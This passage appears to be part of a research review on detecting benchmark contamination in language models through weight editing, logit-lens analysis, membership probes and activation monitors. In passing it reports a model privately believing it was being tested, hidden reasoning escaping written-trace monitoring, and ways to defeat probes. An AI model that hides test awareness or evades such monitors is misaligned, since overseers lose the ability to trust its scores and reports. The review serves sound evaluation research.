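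The edit also suppressed some memories without erasing them. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The two localisation studies also point to different layers. The K-FAC edit targeted layers near the top of the network, while Eichin and colleagues found the strongest effects near the bottom. Dentan and colleagues propose that lower layers handle guessed passages and upper layers handle recalled ones. But Eichin and colleagues found the lower layers most involved even after excluding code and repetitive text, which are the easiest to guess.

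### What a lower score after the edit means

Merullo and colleagues also tested the edited 7B model on ordinary tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model mostly kept its ability to reason but made mistakes in arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same working as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

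Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic errors. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate with precise components that few other tasks use. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares the model's arithmetic to how people rely on memorised multiplication tables. Neither explanation requires the model to have seen the benchmark.

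A tester therefore can't use the edit to show that a score came from memorised items. If a model's GSM8K score fell from 80% to 56%, it would have kept 70% of its original score, which is normal for mathematics after this edit. On the ferry question, an edited model that had never heard of the *Maren* might correctly work out a crossing of an hour and a half, then add it to 9:40 and get 11:20 instead of 11:10. A steady score wouldn't rule out memorisation either, because some memorised text survives the edit. The tester could compare the fall on old questions with the fall on matching new ones, but that again requires a good set of new questions.

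### Memories built on calculation

Removing memorisation without harming reasoning may be difficult because the two can share circuits. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained two tiny models from scratch, a four-layer model to add four-digit numbers and an eight-layer model to answer two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The researchers gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers, which the models could learn only by memorising them.

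Early in training, the addition model gave the correct sums even for the falsified problems, although it had never seen those sums. It learned the false answers only later, and even then it still seemed to compute the correct ones in its intermediate layers. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction by treating it as the final layer's output. For the falsified problems, layer 2 predicted the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10%. By the last layer, the false digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

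In the two-step task, the circuit for answering new questions appeared to be a subset of the circuit for recalling false answers. When the researchers removed the signal for the intermediate person, Adam's mentor, recall of the false answers also got worse, even though a model could in principle have memorised those answers without identifying the mentor.

The addition model stored its exceptions through small changes to existing neurons. For 3536 + 4028, it had memorised 6108 instead of the correct answer, 7564. One neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern of responses stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations sharply reduced recall of the memorised answers, but the model could still add.

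Benchmark contamination is harder to study in this way, because the memorised answer is usually correct. In the addition model, a 6 meant recall and a 7 meant calculation. A model that had memorised the ferry question would reach 11:10 by either recall or calculation, so the logit lens alone could not show which it had used. Du and colleagues also studied models that answered immediately and had no other training, so a large model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

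### Switching between recall and reasoning

Other experiments suggest that recall and reasoning are at least partly separate. Hong and colleagues studied four model families with 7 to 9 billion weights, using six sets of questions. They averaged the residual stream over questions that call for reasoning, did the same for questions that call for memory, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions).

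They could then push a model towards or away from reasoning by adding a multiple of r to its residual stream. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards reasoning raised its GSM8K score from 49.0% to 53.1%. Pushing it the other way raised its score on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 33.4% to 35.6%. Some gains in other models were close to zero.

The direction r separates kinds of question, such as sums and questions about capital cities, but it doesn't show whether a model has seen a particular sum before. Hong and colleagues found that pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores less on GSM8K than on a version with changed names and numbers. They suggest the models may have memorised some of the original problems. But the altered problems may also be harder, which could make scores on them more sensitive to any disturbance.

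Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a cleaner separation between recall and reasoning. Disabling the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were most active in recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. They conclude that early layers support recall and deep layers support reasoning, but their cross-checks fit this poorly. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25.

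### Tracing leaked answers

In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on half of the GSM8K test set, so they knew which benchmark questions the models had seen. They then looked for neurons that behaved differently in contaminated and clean models, and narrowed these down to about 5,000 whose replacement lowered the contaminated model's score but not the clean one's. To correct a score, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the model before fine-tuning.

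| Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on | GSM8K score | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Test questions, one copy | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Test questions, five copies | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |

The method removed most of the inflation, partly because the researchers had selected neurons that would have this effect. It also removed some of the gain from the GSM8K training questions. Zhu and colleagues regard that gain as an unfair advantage from knowing the format, though some of it could be real skill. The method requires an uncontaminated earlier version of the model, which doesn't exist if the leak happened in pre-training.

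Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to tracing a whole route from trigger to answer in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They studied how reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on old benchmarks. They compared a successful and a failed attempt at one MATH-500 problem whose answer is 4. In the successful attempt, the layer 19 MLP gave an early signal, and the layer 23 MLP then strongly raised the probability of "4". In the failed attempt, the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 still favoured "4", but the layer 19 signal was weaker and the model answered 3.

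The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorised answers. When they reset the MLP weights in these layers to their values from before the reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked, but didn't change on a newer benchmark.

Yan and colleagues have only indirect evidence that these questions had leaked. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. But they also report that the original model scored 78% on this MATH-500 group, so it could evidently solve many of the questions some of the time. Reinforcement learning may have made those successes more reliable without making the model recall any answers. The experiment is good evidence that these layers contributed to the higher score, but weaker evidence that they did so by recalling test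 answers.

### Recall inside a long chain of reasoning

Frontier models usually write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which can make recall harder to detect. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested a Qwen mathematics model contaminated with GSM8K questions. When the model could write out its reasoning, it did as well on clean reference questions as on contaminated ones. Its scores showed signs of contamination only when the reasoning was cut short. The model may still have been using its memory when it reasoned in full, but comparing scores could no longer reveal it.

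Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, examined the reasoning OLMo 2 13B wrote out. For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and checked whether it gave higher probabilities to those that appeared more often with the same words in the training data. In one case, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The probabilities it gave the candidates had a correlation of 0.81 with how often each follows "appearing" in the training data. In some settings, association with the immediately preceding words was the strongest influence of this kind on up to 67% of wrong tokens.

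These scores measure how strongly common phrases influence the model's output, not whether it has memorised a particular test item. A correlation with word frequency also doesn't show which parts of the network produced the token.

None of these experiments explains a case like GPT-5.2's recall of `edit_only` while it worked on a Django bug. An explanation would have to identify what in the bug report triggered the memory, where the weights store the link between that trigger and the parameter, and whether the final patch depended on the memory. The recall may happen at a single token, long before the answer. Once the model has written the parameter's name in its reasoning, it can copy the name from there, so the activations at the final answer may show only ordinary copying. A researcher would have to find the token where the name first became likely, block the recall there, and sample many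 continuations to see how often the model still solved the task.

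## Detecting memorisation from a model's internal activations

A tester can look for signs of memorisation in a model's activations without understanding how the model recalls an item. If the activations differ consistently between texts the model trained on and texts it didn't, a simple classifier, called a probe, can learn the difference from examples. Using a probe requires access to the activations, so outsiders can use one on an open-weight model such as Qwen2.5 but not on a closed one.

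### Training a membership probe

To train a probe, a tester needs examples of seen and unseen text, but outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, got round this by making their own examples:

1. Collect texts that the model can't have trained on, either published after its release or written by ChatGPT to resemble the suspect texts.
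2. Choose half of them at random and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half.
3. Run all the texts through the copy and record the activations of one layer at the last token.
4. Train the probe to tell from these activations which half a text belongs to.
5. Run a suspect text through the original model and apply the probe to its activations.

The probe calculates

probability of being training data = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

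Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that the probe learns, one for each activation. If w·x came to 0.85 for the *Maren* problem, the probe would give it a 70% probability of having been in the training data. Liu and colleagues also put each text inside a short template with a question about whether the statement is correct. In one trial, the template they chose raised the AUC from 0.543 to 0.592.

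On WikiMIA, the set of older and newer Wikipedia passages, the probe reached an AUC of 0.698 with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion weights, where guessing would give 0.5. The best of the other methods scored 0.655, and Min-K% scored 0.627. But when the threshold allowed false positives on only 5% of the unseen passages, the probe detected 16.7% of the seen ones, slightly fewer than the 17.3% detected by a simple comparison with the text's compressed size.

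### What else a probe can learn

A model's activations contain information about a text's topic, date, style and difficulty, and a probe will use whatever separates its two groups of examples. Suppose a tester trains a probe on ferry problems from 2015 that were in the model's training data and ones from 2026 that weren't. If the newer problems mention electric ferries more often, the probe can score well just by detecting those mentions.

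Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in training by choosing the two halves at random. But they tested the probe on groups that differ by date, and blind classifiers can separate WikiMIA's two groups without using the language model. The template may make this worse. A model trained on newspaper reports of an event in 2014 will classify a passage about it as correct, even if the passage was never in its training data. The probe could therefore be detecting whether the training data covered the event anywhere.

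The other test set, ArxivMIA, has the same weakness. It compares research abstracts from a training collection with newer ones. On one model, plain loss had an AUC of 0.451, so the unseen abstracts tended to be slightly easier to predict than the seen ones. Training on an abstract would make it easier to predict, so the two groups must differ in some other way.

Differences in difficulty can also mislead a probe. Braun points out that if the probe reads the activations after the model has received the answer, those activations reflect how plausible the model finds that answer. A probe could then separate an easy benchmark from a harder set of new questions even if the model had memorised neither. Matching the difficulty wouldn't fully solve this. A contaminated model finds the answers it has seen more plausible, so the probe would only detect the same inflated accuracy and give no independent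 evidence of its cause.

A model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated provided a much fairer test, because the seen and unseen questions came from the same benchmarks. The probe's AUC fell to 0.540 on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions added to the training data once, and to 0.519 on CommonsenseQA, which was added twice. The other methods scored between 0.461 and 0.530. With about 800 test questions in each group, guessing would score between about 0.47 and 0.53, so of the probe's two results, only the one on PubMedQA differs clearly from chance.

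Even an AUC of 0.540 is of little practical use. By Shihab and colleagues' formula, and assuming bell-shaped scores, a tester using such a probe on a 500-item benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting contamination only if the model had seen at least 78% of the items. Text that appears only once or twice in the training data is hard to detect, but the results still suggest that much of the 0.698 AUC on WikiMIA came from date differences between the seen and unseen texts.

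### A probe with stricter controls

In August 2026, Braun proposed a procedure meant to separate memorisation from these other differences. It starts with a classifier that uses character sequences, text length, punctuation, token embeddings and another model's probabilities, but has no access to the suspect model's computations. If this classifier can tell the suspect questions from the reference questions, the procedure gives no verdict. The main version of the probe uses only what the model receives before it answers.

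How much better the probe does than the text-only classifier is an unreliable measure of memorisation. When Braun tested this measure on simulated activations with no memorisation in them, the false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many features the text-only classifier had. With more features, the classifier was less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison.

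Braun therefore compares the probe's accuracy across layers:

T = Σ w_ℓ (B_ℓ − P_ℓ).

B_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. The fixed weights w_ℓ add up to zero, so adding the same amount at every layer leaves T unchanged, and T no longer depends on how strong the text-only classifier is. P_ℓ is a placebo baseline, the accuracy of a probe trained to separate two groups of reference questions that differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and reference questions do. The model has seen none of these questions, so any change in P_ℓ across layers comes from something other than memorisation.

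Suppose there are three layers with weights −1, 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy rises from 52% to 55% to 58%, and the placebo's from 52% to 54% to 55%. The probe gains 6 points between the first and last layers and the placebo gains 3, so T is 3 points. To check whether chance could explain T, Braun shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time. The procedure needs twice as many reference questions as suspect ones, because half of the reference questions go into the placebo.

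On WikiMIA, the text-only classifier was right about 86% of the time, so the procedure was inconclusive. On passages from the Pile, the classifier did no better than guessing, and the probe detected no sign that two small Pythia models had been trained on them. This agrees with earlier results for text that the models were trained on about once.

Braun then used Oren and colleagues' models with 1.4 billion weights, which had trained on a random selection of questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. One model had trained on each selected question 7 times and another 50 times. Random selection makes the comparison fair, and the text-only classifier was right only 51% of the time.

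| Copies of each question | Text the probe read | Original p-value | p-value with the baseline's variation included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

One result looked significant, but there were reasons to doubt it. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, and T had the opposite sign when the probe read only the question.

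The p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included variation in the placebo baseline, which depends on how the reference questions happen to be split. The original calculation had treated the baseline as exact. When Braun repeated the split eight times, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of T under shuffled labels. Including this variation makes the standard deviation of chance results √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times as large. The result therefore falls from 2.43 standard deviations above zero to 1.47, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's figure.

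The probe therefore detected nothing, even in a model that had seen each question 50 times. Oren and colleagues' ordering test, which uses only token probabilities, detected every test set they planted ten or more times. The two tests rely on different traces, but the comparison shows that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically make a test more sensitive.

Braun allows that the activations may still contain a trace of the questions. A linear probe can miss a signal that takes a more complicated form or appears at another token. In simulations, the procedure reached 80% power only when memorisation produced a difference of roughly one to two accuracy points between the embedding layer and the best layer, and the real baselines were noisier than the simulated ones. Braun leaves open whether language models have a "familiarity" signal that a linear probe can read.

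### Information present and information used

Even if a probe can read something from the activations, the model may make no use of it. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, published in October, tried to measure the two separately. At each layer, they compare three ways of predicting the next token of a reference solution:

decodable information D = L_null − L_probe
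used information U = L_null − L_lens

Each L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct token. For L_null, p comes from token frequencies alone. For L_probe, it comes from a linear probe trained on that layer's activations. For L_lens, it comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer.

Suppose the correct next token in the ferry solution is "11:10". If the three methods give it probabilities of 1%, 20% and 5%, D is log 20 ≈ 3.0 and U is log 5 ≈ 1.6. The layer therefore contains more information about the answer than the model's output step can read from it. The term "used" is too strong, though, because the logit lens only shows how strongly a layer already points to a token. Showing that the final answer depends on that information would require an intervention.

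Dai and colleagues first trained ordinary probes to separate seen from unseen text. For Qwen2-7B on a newer, date-split version of WikiMIA, the AUC reached 0.78 at about layer 20. For Tulu 3, an open model whose post-training data is public, they compared examples from that data with examples left out of it. The AUC was only about 0.54 to 0.61 in the middle and late layers.

The 0.78 was well above the score of a text-only classifier. But that classifier used word frequencies and surface statistics, and a model's activations represent meaning much more fully. They could show that an event is unfamiliar even when no single word indicates its date. The Tulu 3 results are probably closer to what a tester could expect on leaked post-training data.

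Probes also failed to detect questions that the researchers had deliberately trained the model on. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a probe that classified problems as seen or unseen had an AUC between 0.30 and 0.55, depending on the layer, compared with 0.29 to 0.55 before fine-tuning. Plain loss had an AUC of 0.61. D and U rose more for the problems used in fine-tuning than for the others, so measuring information token by token may be more sensitive than a probe's single yes-or-no classification. But each group had only 32 problems, too few to confirm this.

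In the experiment most relevant to current models, Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-7B on 640 mathematics problems, including 64 from MATH-500, and held out another 64 MATH-500 problems. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for format, but did not depend on the text of the reference solution.

| Measure on MATH-500 problems | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
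|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, planted problems | 14.1% | 17.0% |
| Accuracy, held-out problems | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| AUC of plain loss | 0.491 | 0.494 |

The gap in accuracy grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, but a test based on loss still did no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning changed the loss on the reference solutions by the same amount for both groups. The loss test reached an AUC of 0.908 after two rounds of supervised fine-tuning on the planted problems.

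The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, and the gap widened more because accuracy fell on the held-out problems than because it rose on the planted ones. Still, it shows how training on a question could change a model's behaviour without leaving the trace that probability tests detect.

The internal measures did little better. In the deep layers, reinforcement learning raised D by only 0.002 more for planted problems than for held-out ones, and U by 0.028 more. After supervised fine-tuning, those differences were 0.042 and 0.182. The internal measures used the text of the reference solution, which the reward did not use, so a measure focused on the final answer might have detected more. The model's accuracy was the clearest sign of exposure in this experiment.

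### Newer tools for reading activations

A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. Newer methods are meant to describe in words whatever an activation represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so descriptions that leave out important information score lower.

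Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. For SWE-bench, a tester could check whether the descriptions include a bug's original fix before the model has worked one out. Such a description would be a lead to check, because the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own audit findings with independent methods.

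Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that omits groups of activations with poor readouts. In their evaluations, it more reliably found the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. A tester might use it to look for `edit_only` in a model's activations before the name appears in its written reasoning.

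On 3 December 2026, Anthropic published a statement of its interpretability team's priorities, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

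*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for the change, and it also applies to contamination. OpenAI's staff learned from GPT-5.2's written reasoning that it remembered `edit_only`. A model that used the same memory without mentioning it could write the same patch and leave no such evidence.

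### Whether a trustworthy negative needs interpretability

The main argument for interpretability is that behavioural tests can miss memorised items. A model that has stored an item can respond to every prompt a tester tries in the same way as a model that never stored it, so a negative result doesn't show that the item wasn't memorised.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in open-weight models that had been trained to lose hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, a process called unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who only measured accuracy on cybersecurity questions could mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

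Information hidden inside a model can also matter later. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, the benefit of leaked benchmark questions nearly vanished, then returned after post-training on data without those questions.

But the distinction matters less for a particular score than for a claim about what the weights contain. A model's score isn't inflated if it has stored the ferry answer but the memory doesn't affect how often it answers correctly. Looking inside the model could warn testers that later training might make the memory useful again. If that happens, they can measure the effect by testing the new version, without having to explain the memory.

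When a probe finds nothing, the model may never have stored the item, or it may have stored it in a form the probe can't read. Internal tools can't yet reliably tell these cases apart. Ruling out every such form would require a nearly complete account of how the network works, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer treat a complete account as the main goal of their interpretability research. A probe is also easy to defeat because, as Braun notes, a developer could remove a linear signal from the activations while leaving the model's behaviour largely intact.

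Complete records of the training data can make it unnecessary to examine a model's activations. If they show that neither a benchmark question nor any equivalent was in the data, the model can't have memorised it. But complete records are hard to get, and they are hard to search because word matching misses most rewritten copies. Records are most convincing when dates show that a question couldn't have been in the data, as with a contest held after the training cutoff.

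Access also limits how much internal tools can add. They could help outsiders most with models like Qwen2.5, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. But outsiders can already run completion and probability tests on those models, so a probe would be useful only if it detected memorisation that these tests miss.

Fresh questions and planted items give a stronger reason to think interpretability is unnecessary, because they measure how exposure affects scores. A developer can compare accuracy on planted and held-out questions without knowing how the model stores anything. However, the effect of planted copies may differ from the effect of unknown leaks of an older benchmark. Fresh questions can test the older benchmark directly, but only if they are as difficult as the original questions and there are enough of them to detect a small effect.

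Internal evidence could help explain why a model's score drops on new questions. Braun gives the example of a model that does better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, the matching set. The model may have memorised GSM8K questions or become used to their style, or GSM1k may be slightly harder in some way that the matching missed. If a probe known to detect item memorisation found none, familiarity with the style or a harder GSM1k would become more likely explanations. This would help a developer decide what to fix. Someone who only wants to know how the model handles new school mathematics problems can use the GSM1k score without knowing the cause.

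Validating a tool that reads internal activations requires questions known to be in or out of the training data, which behavioural tests also lack. With 500 questions planted in the training data and 500 matching questions left out, a tester could measure a probe's error rates. But the tester could also compare the model's accuracy on the two groups and see how much planting the questions changed its score, without using the probe. The probe is therefore useful only if its results carry over to questions or models for which the tester doesn't know what was in the training data.

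Liu and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that a probe trained on one kind of text will work on another. With the same small model, a probe trained on Wikipedia passages had an AUC of 0.743 on WikiMIA but only 0.518 on research abstracts, close to guessing. Zarzecki and colleagues found the same weakness in behavioural tests.

A well-understood mechanism might transfer to new models better than a statistical pattern. If researchers knew which computation retrieves a stored answer, they could look for it in a new model and block it on one question at a time. They would still need to compare questions the model had and had not seen in training, to check that the computation was recall and not some other process. Weight editing, for example, disrupts arithmetic along with recall. Nobody has identified such a mechanism reliably enough to rule out memorisation in a frontier model's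 benchmark score.

Whether a tester needs interpretability therefore depends on the claim. A tester with enough matching new questions can show without it that recall raised a score by less than, say, 3 points. Showing that a model stored nothing about an item it may have trained on would require a far more complete understanding of the network than anyone has.

Internal tools are better suited to following up a suspicion of memorisation than to ruling it out. If a readout shows `edit_only` before the model has written it, a researcher can run the task many times with and without that signal suppressed, and count how many more patches fail when it is suppressed. Suppressing an unrelated signal of similar strength would show how many of those failures come from disturbing the activations at all.
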